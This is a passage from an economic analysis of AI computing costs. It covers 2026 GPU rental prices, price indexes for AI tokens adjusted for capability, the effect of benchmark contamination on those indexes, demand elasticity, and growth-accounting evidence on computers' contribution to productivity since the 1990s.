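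The next table combines Ornn's rent index with Nebius's list prices. Ornn, a rental platform, publishes an index of on-demand rents, which customers pay by the hour without a commitment. The index's spring figures come from the investor Tunguz, and the autumn ones from *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The Nebius prices come from Scott (2026), *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to Hopper's successor, Blackwell.

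| Chip and price | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Ornn index | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (mid-April) | 114% |
| B200, Ornn index | $6.38 (early September) | $8.92 (early December) | 40% |
| H100, Nebius list price | $2.95 (May) | $4.50 (1 October) | 53% |
| B300, Nebius list price | $6.10 (May) | $9.50 (1 October) | 56% |

Rents on the H200, a later Hopper chip, also rose a lot. It cost about $2.03 an hour in early March, according to Tunguz's figures. By 23 November it rented for about $6.50, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Ornn and SemiAnalysis compile their figures differently, so the apparent tripling is only approximate.

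On Nvidia's earnings call on 17 November, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia was by then shipping Vera Rubin, two generations newer, in volume. Doubling is the best case, and Nvidia has an interest in persuading buyers that its chips hold their value. Still, any increase is hard to reconcile with the table of values above, in which a chip's rent falls by two fifths a year. The renewals happened during a shortage, so they don't show what an old chip would earn once Vera Rubin is easy to get.

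*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) contrasts rising chip rents, based on data from Silicon Data, with falling prices for tokens, the units in which AI companies sell their services.

### The reversal in late November

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks, according to the Chinese newswire 财联社's account of the article on 1 December, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

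The 财联社 report also gives smaller declines. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, leased B200 and B300 chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average. Ornn's on-demand rent for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. SpaceX, which rents out part of its computing capacity, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12.

华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, replied that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections, and that rents on large, well-connected clusters were still rising sharply. He isn't neutral, since SpaceX both rents out chips and is looking for more to rent. But he may well be right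 that there are now two markets, because a company training a large model can't use thousands of chips scattered across small sites.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents to new supply. For most of 2026, large AI companies had locked nearly all new capacity into contracts of up to five years, leaving little for shorter leases. Then an Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies began adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short leases. New American export rules also returned to the market about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. Trading picked up as rents fell, which suggests that supply was expanding, because a collapse in demand alone would have reduced both.

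Demand may have weakened too. 财联社 also blames more expensive financing and delays in building data centres, which leave AI companies with less use for chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented.

The size of the fall is uncertain, partly because of how the indexes work. SemiAnalysis combines prices collected from the web with survey data, which it has only for the H100. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the index rejects implausibly large jumps and, when a source's new price is missing, carries the last one forward for a limited time. These rules keep out errors, but they could also delay the index in showing a real, sudden fall. Privately negotiated contracts are even harder to observe. Even so, Ornn's early-December price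 for renting a B200 was still 40% higher than three months before, so the reversal had undone only a small part of the year's rise in on-demand rents.

### Production cost and margin

A customer's rent covers production costs and the margins of both the chip's manufacturer and its owner. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,600 to produce. Another $2,400 covers research, sales and administration, and about $20,000 is operating profit. These figures are based on Nvidia's averages across all products, so the margin on any one chip may differ. The production cost includes the profits of Nvidia's suppliers.

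User cost is proportional to the purchase price, so it splits the same way. Of the $14,910 that the chip's owner needs in the first year, about $3,800 reflects the cost of production and $11,100 reflects Nvidia's gross margin. If competition cut that margin from about 75% to 50%, the chip's price would fall by half without any improvement in engineering, though this could happen only once.

The owner's margin is the rent minus user cost and running costs. When Nebius raised the hourly price of an H100 from $2.95 to $4.50, it had presumably installed most of those chips already, and its running costs can't have risen by nearly $1.55 an hour in five months. Nearly all of the increase must have been scarcity rent. 中财网 reports that at current rents a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months. In the worked example, break-even rents take more than three years to add up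 to the purchase price.

The margin for data-centre builders depends on the length of the contract. In *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, and five-year contracts bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Construction and equipment cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread evenly over five years.

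Part of the gap between short and long contracts reflects depreciation rather than scarcity. A chip loses most of its value early, so a customer who leaves after six months has used it during its most expensive period. In the worked example, the break-even rent for the first year alone is $14,910, but a flat five-year rent that leaves the owner equally well off is about $7,500 a year. So even without a shortage, chips would cost about twice as much per year on a one-year lease as on a five-year one. The short contracts in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison pay two to four times as much as the long ones. Shortage would then account for between almost none and about half of the short-term price. The true share is probably towards the upper end, because buildings and power equipment lose value more slowly than chips.

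Silicon Data compiles a forward curve, which shows the rents the market expects, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than renting on demand. Some buyers were paying extra to be sure of having chips. They would not have done so if they had expected rents to fall by a third each year.

### What a year of rising rents implies for the long-run trend

Suppose the rent for a fixed amount of computing doubles in a year when the trend would have cut it by a third, leaving it at three times its trend level. If rents then resume falling by a third a year, customers will stay a little under three years behind the trend. That delay is serious for a start-up with enough money for one year, but it barely shows in a price series that has fallen by about 35% a year since 1940.

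A lasting break in the trend would take more than high rents. If production costs kept falling by a third each year while rents stayed level, owners would be charging more than seven times their user cost after five years. Margins that large would attract many builders, as they had begun to do by November. But builders face real obstacles. Phillips expects rising borrowing costs and regulatory resistance to new construction to make AI more expensive to provide. Nvidia could also raise its prices and capture the scarcity rent itself, in which case the purchase price of performance would stop falling too. That would be much stronger evidence of a break than a rise in rents, but Epoch AI's figures showed the purchase price still falling up to the end of 2025.

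Forecasts based on a few months of rents have a poor record. In late 2025 most observers expected rents to fall steeply, but they rose. In September 2026 Nebius's management indicated that it could sell all of its 2027 capacity immediately, but two months later reporters were writing about unsold servers.

Customers who paid $8.92 an hour for a B200 evidently expected to get at least that much value from it, and many would have rented more at a lower price. For them, computing was a large expense and a limit on what they could do, so in 2026 it was far from a nearly free input. We can't generalize from these customers to the rest of the economy, where most firms spend little on AI chips and would hardly notice if the rent doubled.

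## The price of AI services per token, per unit of capability and per finished task

Most firms that use AI pay a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each token a model reads or writes, rather than renting chips themselves. A token is a unit of text of about three quarters of a word. The cost of producing one is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour, so tokens can get cheaper while chip rents rise. If rents go up by half and each chip produces three times as many tokens, the cost of a token falls by half. Better model design can produce gains of this size. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) calculates that this cuts the computing needed per token by a factor of 18.

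But the amount of useful work done per token varies between models. A better model does more with each token, and newer models often use many more tokens for the same job.

### One buyer's bill

Suppose a software company pays for an AI model to fix bugs. Each failed attempt takes $10 worth of an engineer's time to detect. In year two, the company can buy either a new, better model or a cheap one exactly as good as its year-one model.

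| | Year one | Year two, new model | Year two, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Tokens per attempt | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| AI cost per fixed bug | $4.00 | $5.00 | $1.20 |
| Engineers' time per fixed bug | $10.00 | $1.11 | $10.00 |
| Total cost per fixed bug | $14.00 | $6.11 | $11.20 |

The company chooses the new model because it saves the engineers so much time. It now pays 25% less per token, and 70% less per token at a given level of capability, but its AI bill for each bug fixed has risen 25%.

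Growth accounting requires the price at fixed capability. The AI bill per finished task is closer to what the company cares about, but on its own it would be misleading here, because it rose in a year when the full cost of fixing a bug fell by 56%. AI's share of that cost rose from 29% to 82% even though computing became much cheaper for this company, as happens when the elasticity of substitution is above one.

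### An index of posted prices

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents the most careful price index for AI services so far. It draws on 4,605 benchmark scores and 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models sold by 86 providers. Most of the prices come from archived web pages. Each is a weighted average that counts three input tokens, which the model reads, for every output token, which it writes.

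No single benchmark covers every model, so Zhu estimates capability from all the scores together, with a formula from educational testing:

log(score ÷ (1 − score)) = sharpness × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty) + error

Sharpness measures how well a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks have scores for both older and newer models, so they can be used to compare the two generations, as examiners reuse a few questions to compare one year's students with the next year's. Zhu then runs a hedonic regression like the one for chips, with capability in place of speed. The regression covers 13 months at a time because the premium buyers pay for extra capability has been shrinking.

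From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing model, fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The hedonic index, which adjusts for capability, fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89 (10% to 59%). The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but they also became more capable, an improvement worth 0.58 a year at market prices. The hedonic index therefore fell entirely because developers sold better models at similar prices. According to Zhu, the American consumer price index follows identical software products without hedonic adjustment, and an official index of AI services built that way would miss most of the fall.

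Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini first appear in the data in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano in September. Over the seven months from January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. At its average pace, it would have fallen by 0.30. Chip rents were rising for much of the same period, which may have made developers less willing to sell new models at low prices, but seven months is too short to establish a connection.

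Posted prices leave out discounts for large customers, so the prices firms paid could have fallen faster or more slowly. The index is also sensitive to the data source. An earlier version of the paper found a fall of 0.73 a year over a period ending in August 2026. Zhu later dropped August, the only month with prices from live web pages, because the change of source had produced that month's fall. The 203 models with prices in both July and August showed a median change of zero.

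### How contaminated benchmarks change the result

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it may lead a model to score higher than its real ability warrants.

Zhu tested for contamination by checking whether models from different years, but with the same estimated capability, got different scores on a benchmark. Zhu used this test instead of comparing models released before and after a benchmark's publication because seven of the ten linking benchmarks are older than nearly every model in the data. Scores differed on six of the nine benchmarks where the test was possible. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

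Zhu then re-estimated capability without those six benchmarks. The new ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the price index changed a lot. The table gives the annual fall in price, with its 95% interval, for three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability.

| Treatment of uncertain capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
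|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range | 40% (10% to 59%) | 29% (rise of 19% to fall of 55%) |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 53% (35% to 66%) | 30% (0% to 51%) |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 59% (45% to 70%) | 32% (4% to 51%) |

Zhu chose the random draws before running the analysis. The draws do not account for each model's price, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price and makes the estimate conservative.

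Removing benchmarks can change the estimated fall in price without changing how models rank. Suppose that last year a basic model cost $1 and scored 100, and a better one cost $2 and scored 110, so ten more points doubled the price. This year a new model scores 130 and also costs $2. At last year's rate, a score of 130 would have cost $8, so the price has fallen 75%. If removing some suspect benchmarks lowers the basic model's score to 90 and leaves the other scores the same, the models keep their order, but it now takes 20 points to double the price. A score of 130 would then have cost $4 last year, and the price has fallen only 50%.

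This is roughly what happened in Zhu's data. With the best estimates treated as exact, the models on sale improved by about one and a half standard deviations, whether or not the index includes the suspect benchmarks. But a model one standard deviation better than another cost 2.7 times as much when the index includes all ten benchmarks, and only 1.6 times as much without the suspect ones.

Prices at constant capability almost certainly fell faster than the prices of existing models, since the central estimate shows this in all six cases. The rate of decline is much less certain. Central estimates range from 29% to 59% a year, which includes the 33% that Epoch AI found for AI chips, so we can't tell from Zhu's index whether AI services got cheaper faster than the hardware they run on.

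### What buyers paid

An index of posted prices gives unused models as much weight as popular ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids this by using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of text. The table compares its annual rates with Zhu's.

| | Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | Zhang and colleagues, February 2024 to October 2026 |
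|---|---|---|
| Same model, all models counted equally | −7% | −14% |
| Same model, weighted by tokens sold | no estimate | +11% |
| Average price per token | +7% (posted) | −17% (paid) |
| Price at constant capability | −40% | −71% |

The weighted price of existing models rose because introductory offers on two popular ones ended. The price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash more than tripled in July 2025, and the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly quadrupled at the end of August 2026.

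Zhang and colleagues also find that a leading model loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival firms take most of that revenue, and price cuts play almost no part in the shift. An old model's list price soon applies to very few sales, so there is good reason to prefer a hedonic index to a matched-model one.

Weighting by sales probably explains some of the difference between the 71% and 40% price falls. Zhu had usage data for 56 models in 2025, and weighting them by tokens increased the annual fall from 86% to 95%. The two figures also cover different periods. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually quick to switch to a better deal, and they don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. The 71% figure also relies on benchmark scores, so contamination could affect it too.

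Some studies report far larger falls because they follow only the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Zhu cites Appenzeller's 2024 estimate of about tenfold a year and a study by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI that found falls of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These rates are relevant to a buyer who needs exactly that level of performance and switches as soon as a cheaper model comes out. A similar calculation on Zhu's own data gives much slower falls. The lowest price fell 37% a year among models better than the January 2025 median, and 57% a year among those above the top-quarter cut-off.

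### Dividing a price by a score

Bontadini and colleagues adjust for capability more simply. They take 21 model releases from March 2023 to March 2026, average each model's input and output prices at launch, and divide by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They leave two releases out of the trend and give six expensive ones a quarter of the normal weight. The price per token fell 24.5% a year, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 46% to a rise of 6%. Adjusted for capability, the price fell 38.5% a year, with an interval from 14% to 56%.

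The adjusted figure is close to Zhu's 40%, but the match is weak support because the adjusted figure depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. The scale gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. If the two models had the same token price, dividing by these scores would show a 13% fall in the price of capability. Subtracting 100 from every score would preserve the differences between models, but the price of capability would then appear to have fallen 40%, because the scores would be 30 and 50. Zhu's regression avoids this problem by using only the differences between scores and estimating their value from market prices.

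The scores implied by the appendix also don't match the scale the paper describes. The appendix lists the token index and the capability-adjusted index for each release, and dividing one by the other gives the model's score relative to GPT-4. This ratio is 1.35 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.75 for GPT-5 and 1.86 for GPT-5.4 Pro, the last model in the series. GPT-5's ratio is therefore 30% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but scores of 150 and 130 would make it only 15% higher.

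The paper's stated growth rates don't resolve this. According to the paper, the best models gained 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year after that. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, these rates imply that GPT-4 would have scored about 118 in March 2023 and the best models about 156 three years later. This 32% gain, compared with 86% in the appendix, would add about 0.09 a year in logs to the price decline, less than half of the 0.21 that the paper reports. The capability-adjusted price would then fall about 31% a year instead of 38.5%. The reported trend follows from the appendix's scores, but those scores can't have come from the scale in the text.

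The paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its dates look wrong. It dates GPT-5's release to January 2026, but Zhu reports prices for GPT-5 mini and nano from September 2025.

Another problem is that Bontadini and colleagues leave out DeepSeek-R1, treating it as a one-off competition shock, even though customers who switched to it did pay less. R1 launched at $1.37 per million tokens, about a tenth of the trend price. In Zhu's index, it accounts for about a third of the fall in February 2025.

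### Cheap models and flagships

Prices have fallen more slowly for firms that always buy the best model than for firms satisfied with last year's quality. Using 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, Du estimates that the price of an input token halved every 1.10 years for economy models (a fall of 47% a year), every 1.55 years for mid-range models (36%) and every 3.59 years for flagships (18%). The flagship trend is very weak, explaining only 3% of the variation in flagship prices.

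Du sorts models by price, which may have created some of this difference. Flagships have input prices above $5 per million tokens, economy models cost less than 50 cents, and mid-range models fall in between. If a developer replaces a $6 flagship with a better model at $4, the new model counts as mid-range, so the flagship average can't fall below $5 however cheap good models become. Du also seems to apply the limits inconsistently. The paper lists GPT-4 as a flagship, but its main example of falling mid-range prices starts with GPT-4 at $30.

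Individual prices still suggest that flagships get cheaper in occasional large steps. In the data of Bontadini and colleagues, Anthropic launched Opus models at an average of $45 per million tokens in March 2024, June 2025 and August 2025, then Opus 4.6 at $15 in February 2026. Competition can also remove a premium quickly. By Du's figures, reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, cost 83 times as much per token as other models in the third quarter of 2024 and 19 times as much in the fourth. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1, and for one quarter reasoning models were cheaper than the rest. Du concludes that the premium reflected market power, because nobody could profitably charge 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. But a new competitor may be willing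 to sell at a loss, so a low price doesn't prove that costs are low.

### Tokens per task

Coding agents are programs that let a model write, run and correct code over many steps. Their average token use per request on OpenRouter rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. The price per token would have had to fall 65% in those seven months to keep the cost of a request constant. If it fell at 17% a year, the rate for the average price paid on the marketplace, a request cost about 2.6 times as much in October as in March. Even if it fell at 71% a year, the rate for constant capability, a request would have cost 40% more than in March.

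The cost of a finished task may have risen less than that. A request is a single call to a model, and an agent may now finish in one long request what used to take several short ones. Agents also resend much of the same text at each step, and developers often charge less for text they have already processed. And customers may be giving agents harder work than before.

Zhu tried to measure the price of a finished task directly, by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. The results don't show whether the price fell or rose. The version of the index that Zhu chose in advance fell at a rate of about 38% a year from March to July 2026, but its interval runs from a fall of 77% a year to a rise of 86%. Two other versions, which start earlier, rose, but their intervals also include no change. The main difficulty is that the testing firm Artificial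 Analysis counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. The index therefore can't show whether a model's token use changed over time.

Emberson and Roodman, in an Epoch AI report that Zhu summarises, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Their estimate accounts for the number of tokens used and takes the cheapest way to reach each level. Zhu's data can't be used to test it because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest option. Bills can still rise despite such a fall. In the bug-fixing example, the cheap model cut the AI cost of a fixed bug by 70%, but the company chose to pay more for a better model.

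### How demand responds to price

Whether customers spend more on AI as it gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity they buy rises when the price falls by 1%. For a firm that keeps its output the same, the elasticity of demand for an input equals σ × (1 − the input's share of cost). If AI takes 3% of costs and σ is 1.5, the elasticity is 1.46. A good estimate of firms' elasticity of demand for AI would therefore be close to σ.

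The estimates so far mostly measure how customers switch between developers when prices change, not how total demand responds. Zhang and colleagues find an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model on OpenRouter, so a developer that raises its price 10% loses roughly 7% of its sales, some of which may go to rivals. This estimate is probably too low even as a measure of switching, because a developer facing such a small response could raise its price, earn more revenue and serve fewer tokens. Better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which hides part of the effect of price. Other methods, which use changes in list prices and estimates of profit margins, give price coefficients of up to about 2.

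The paper also looks at whether customers use more tokens per request when tokens are cheaper. Two of its estimates imply that a 10% price cut raises tokens per request by a little over 1%, but another implies that it lowers them by about 2%. The data therefore don't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, because firms with important tasks keep paying for expensive models. It also finds some evidence of the Jevons paradox, in which total use of something rises when it becomes cheaper or more efficient. When some models became very cheap and fast, people gave them longer texts, ran them more often and used more tokens in total. However, the expensive models are also better, so their heavy use doesn't show that price has little effect.

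Comparing growth in usage with the fall in price doesn't give a reliable elasticity of demand either. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price paid fell by about 40%. Treating all the growth as a response to price gives an elasticity of about 19. But many customers were new to the marketplace, and many used AI for work that no model could do in early 2024.

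Rapid growth in spending is therefore compatible with a low elasticity. Zhang and colleagues put the growth of OpenAI's total revenue at 1.1 a year in logs, or roughly a tripling each year. If the price of constant capability falls 40% a year and the elasticity is only 0.5, cheaper AI on its own would reduce spending by 23% a year. For revenue to triple, demand at any given price would have to grow almost fourfold each year. That is possible while firms are still finding out what AI can do for them, but it can't continue for long once most of them use it.

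## How cheaper computing enters the growth accounts

Cheaper computing raises economic growth in two ways. Companies that make computers and chips get more output from the same labour and capital, which growth accountants count as growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Companies that use computers buy more of them as prices fall, so each hour of work has more computing capital behind it, which economists call capital deepening. Jorgenson (2001) stresses this distinction in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*. Using more computers makes workers more productive, but it raises TFP only if it has spillovers, which are benefits that the buyers of the computers didn't pay for.

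### The two routes in numbers

Suppose the price of a year's use of computing falls 9% a year while total income in dollars grows 5%. If firms keep spending 3% of income on computing, they buy about 15% more of it each year. Growth accounting multiplies the income share by the growth in quantity:

0.03 × 15% = 0.45 percentage points of output growth a year

To get the effect on output per hour, growth accountants subtract the growth of hours from the growth of computing. If hours grow 1% a year, capital deepening adds 0.03 × 14%, or 0.42 percentage points, to annual growth in output per hour.

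Economists can't observe the share directly when firms own their computers, because a firm pays itself no rent. They estimate it by multiplying the value of the computers by their user cost. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, do this for American personal computers in 1997. They add a net return of about 4%, depreciation of about 30% and a price fall of 34%, so $100 worth of computers had to earn $68 a year. An office building that loses 2% of its value a year would have to earn only $6 per $100. Information technology made up 4% of the value of America's tangible capital in 1999, but Jorgenson's figures imply that it earned about 13% of capital's income.

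Economists usually infer TFP growth in computer making from prices. Suppose wages and other input costs rise 3% a year everywhere. In most of the economy, TFP grows 1% a year, so prices rise 2%. If computer prices fall 18% a year, TFP in computer making must be growing about 21% a year, or 20 points faster than elsewhere. If computers make up 1.5% of total output, this difference adds 0.3 points a year to TFP growth in the whole economy.

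A country that imports all its computers misses the 0.3 points that come from making them but still gets the capital deepening. The two contributions can be added without double counting, because one is the extra computers and the other is the extra goods and services that people produce with them.

Inferring TFP growth from prices gives the wrong answer if profit margins change. Oliner and Sichel checked this for the late 1990s, when chip prices fell unusually fast. They found that Intel's net profit margin had risen from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, so shrinking margins were unlikely to explain the fall in prices. The risk is larger for today's AI chips, because Nvidia's margin makes up most of their price. If competition cut that margin enough to halve the price, an economist using this method would wrongly conclude that TFP had doubled.

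### From the productivity paradox to the revival of the 1990s

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel answered in 1994 that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to have made much difference. By their later estimates, the stock of computer hardware grew about 17% a year between 1991 and 1995, but because its income share was only 1.4%, it contributed about a quarter of a percentage point a year to total output growth of about 3%.

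After 1995, growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6% a year to nearly 2.7%. The contribution of computer hardware to output growth rose to about 0.6 percentage points, and the combined contribution of hardware, software and communication equipment rose from about half a point to 1.1 points. Oliner and Sichel attribute nearly half a point of the increase in growth of output per hour to the use of this technology, and another quarter of a point to efficiency gains in making computers and the chips inside them. Together these account for about two thirds of the increase.

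Jorgenson's data show a similar change. Between 1995 and 1999 the price of computer services fell about 25% a year in logarithmic terms, and their quantity grew 36%. These services accounted for about 1.5% of national income, which implies that they contributed roughly 0.55 percentage points a year to economic growth. For 1990–95, when their quantity grew 20% a year and their share was about 1.1%, the same calculation gives 0.22 points.

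Estimates of the contribution from using computer hardware nevertheless vary widely. The table includes two that Oliner and Sichel discuss, one by Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh and one by Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve Board. It also includes Whelan's *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002), which calculates the contribution in two ways. All figures are percentage points of output growth a year.

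| | Earlier period | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | about 0.25 (1991–95) | about 0.6 (1996–99) |
| Whelan, standard method | 0.21 (1990–95) | 0.57 (1996–98) |
| Whelan, allowing for obsolescence | 0.33 (1990–95) | 0.82 (1996–98) |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | about 0.18 (1974–95) | 0.36 (1996–98) |
| Kiley | negative | negative |

Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimate is low partly because their measure of output is broader. It includes the services of owner-occupied homes and consumer durables, so business computers make up a smaller share of the total. Jorgenson and Stiroh also assume that new equipment takes a year to become productive, which lowers the estimate further when investment is accelerating.

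Kiley assumes that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and that the disruption grows with the rate of investment. In his model, the disruption during an investment boom reduces output by more than the existing computers add. Once the boom ends, he expects computers to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Oliner and Sichel object to the model's implication that the cost of software, training and support falls away when a system matures. Their objection seems right for routine support, but it doesn't rule out large one-off costs when a firm reorganises its work around new machines.

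Robert Gordon of Northwestern University disputed, on different grounds, that using computers had raised productivity growth. After removing the part of the speed-up he attributed to the business cycle and to changes in price measurement, he found that productivity growth had risen by only 0.3 points, all of it from computer manufacturing and none from the firms that bought the computers. When the government revised the national accounts, his estimate rose to 0.5 points, with about 0.3 still from manufacturing and the other 0.2 from other causes. His original conclusion had therefore depended heavily on data that later changed.

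Estimates of the gains from making computers agree much more closely. Oliner and Sichel's figures imply that computers and the chips inside them added about 0.47 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the late 1990s. Whelan also gets 0.47, and Jorgenson gets 0.50 for information technology as a whole. But these estimates aren't independent, since all three rely on largely the same official price indexes.

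By the start of the 2000s, economists were coming to agree that both making and using information technology had contributed substantially to the revival in U.S. productivity growth, Stiroh wrote in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*. It was less clear whether the revival would last. Jorgenson traced it to 1995, when chip makers began introducing new generations every two years instead of every three, and he warned against extrapolating from such a recent change. Whelan thought the pace of improvement in computer making was unlikely to last. Productivity growth did slow in the mid-2000s.

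In more recent data, software makes the largest contribution. Bontadini and colleagues cite their own related research, in which making and using software accounts for roughly half of American labour productivity growth and about half of its acceleration since 2017.

### Counting old computers

The gap between Whelan's two estimates comes from how he counts old machines. Oliner and Sichel give the example of a firm with one new Pentium computer and two three-year-old 486 machines, each half as powerful as the Pentium. The firm scraps every computer after four years. If the old machines still work as well as ever, the firm has the computing power of two Pentiums. But the old machines have only a year of use left, so together they would sell for about a quarter of a Pentium's price. Measured by market value, the firm has only one and a quarter Pentiums.

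Growth accounting requires measuring capital by how much it can produce rather than by its resale value. The American national accounts measured computers by resale value, and Whelan argues that this seriously understated how much computing capacity firms had.

His explanation starts from the cost of keeping a computer running. In 1998, according to the consulting firm Gartner, companies spent $2.30 on technical staff and consultants for every dollar of hardware. Suppose a $1,000 computer costs $150 a year to support. As newer machines arrive, the firm moves people and work to them, and the old computer produces less of value. Once its output is worth less than $150 a year, the firm scraps it, even if it still works. Buyers of used computers expect this, so the price falls quickly while the machine still does its full share of the work.

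There is good evidence for this account. Even after correcting for the better quality of new models, used mainframes, terminals, storage devices and printers lost 27% to 35% of their value a year, compared with 10% to 15% for many other kinds of machinery. Wear can hardly explain the difference, because the price data came from IBM equipment and IBM's maintenance contracts covered repairs. For mainframes and terminals, Whelan's model fits the prices best with no physical decay.

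Whelan estimates that in 1997 the working stock of personal computers was 44% larger than the value-based measure, and the working stock of mainframes 72% larger. The working stock and the value-based measure grew at about the same rate in the 1990s, so most of the increase in computers' contribution comes from a larger income share. Output is the same under both measures, so the extra growth Whelan credits to computer capital is subtracted from TFP.

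His preferred figures for output per hour in American business, in percentage points a year, are:

| | 1974–1995 | 1996–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.16 | 2.15 |
| From using more computers | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| From TFP growth in making computers | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Everything else | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Computers account for 0.73 points of the one-point improvement. Changes in how the government measured prices probably account for another 0.3, so Whelan attributes essentially all of the genuine speed-up to computers.

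Oliner and Sichel think Whelan's estimate of the computer stock is too large. If two old 486 machines can't run the latest software, they are a poor substitute for one Pentium, however well they do their old jobs. Oliner and Sichel use a stock that allows for some loss of usefulness with age, but concede that their own estimate of computers' contribution to growth could be a tenth or two of a percentage point too low. The dispute affects the size of the contribution more than its increase. Between the early and late 1990s, the contribution rose by 0.36 percentage points under Whelan's standard method and by 0.49 points when he allowed for obsolescence.

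### Relative prices in a two-sector model

Byrne and Corrado combine both routes in a model of an economy with two sectors. One produces information and communication technology (ICT) and the other produces everything else. Both use the same inputs in the same proportions and sell in competitive markets, so they can differ only in TFP growth:

yearly fall in the relative price of ICT = TFP growth in the ICT sector − TFP growth in the other sector

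If ICT prices fall 10% a year relative to other prices, TFP in the ICT sector is growing 10 points faster. In the long run, this raises growth in output per hour by:

(income of ICT capital + other firms' purchases of ICT services) ÷ labour income × relative price fall

\+ ICT's share of final output × relative price fall

The first line measures the gain from using ICT and the second the gain from producing it. Dividing by labour income accounts for further investment. When cheaper computing raises output, firms invest part of the gain in buildings and machines as well as computers, which raises output again. The smaller labour's share of income, the more these later rounds of investment add to output.

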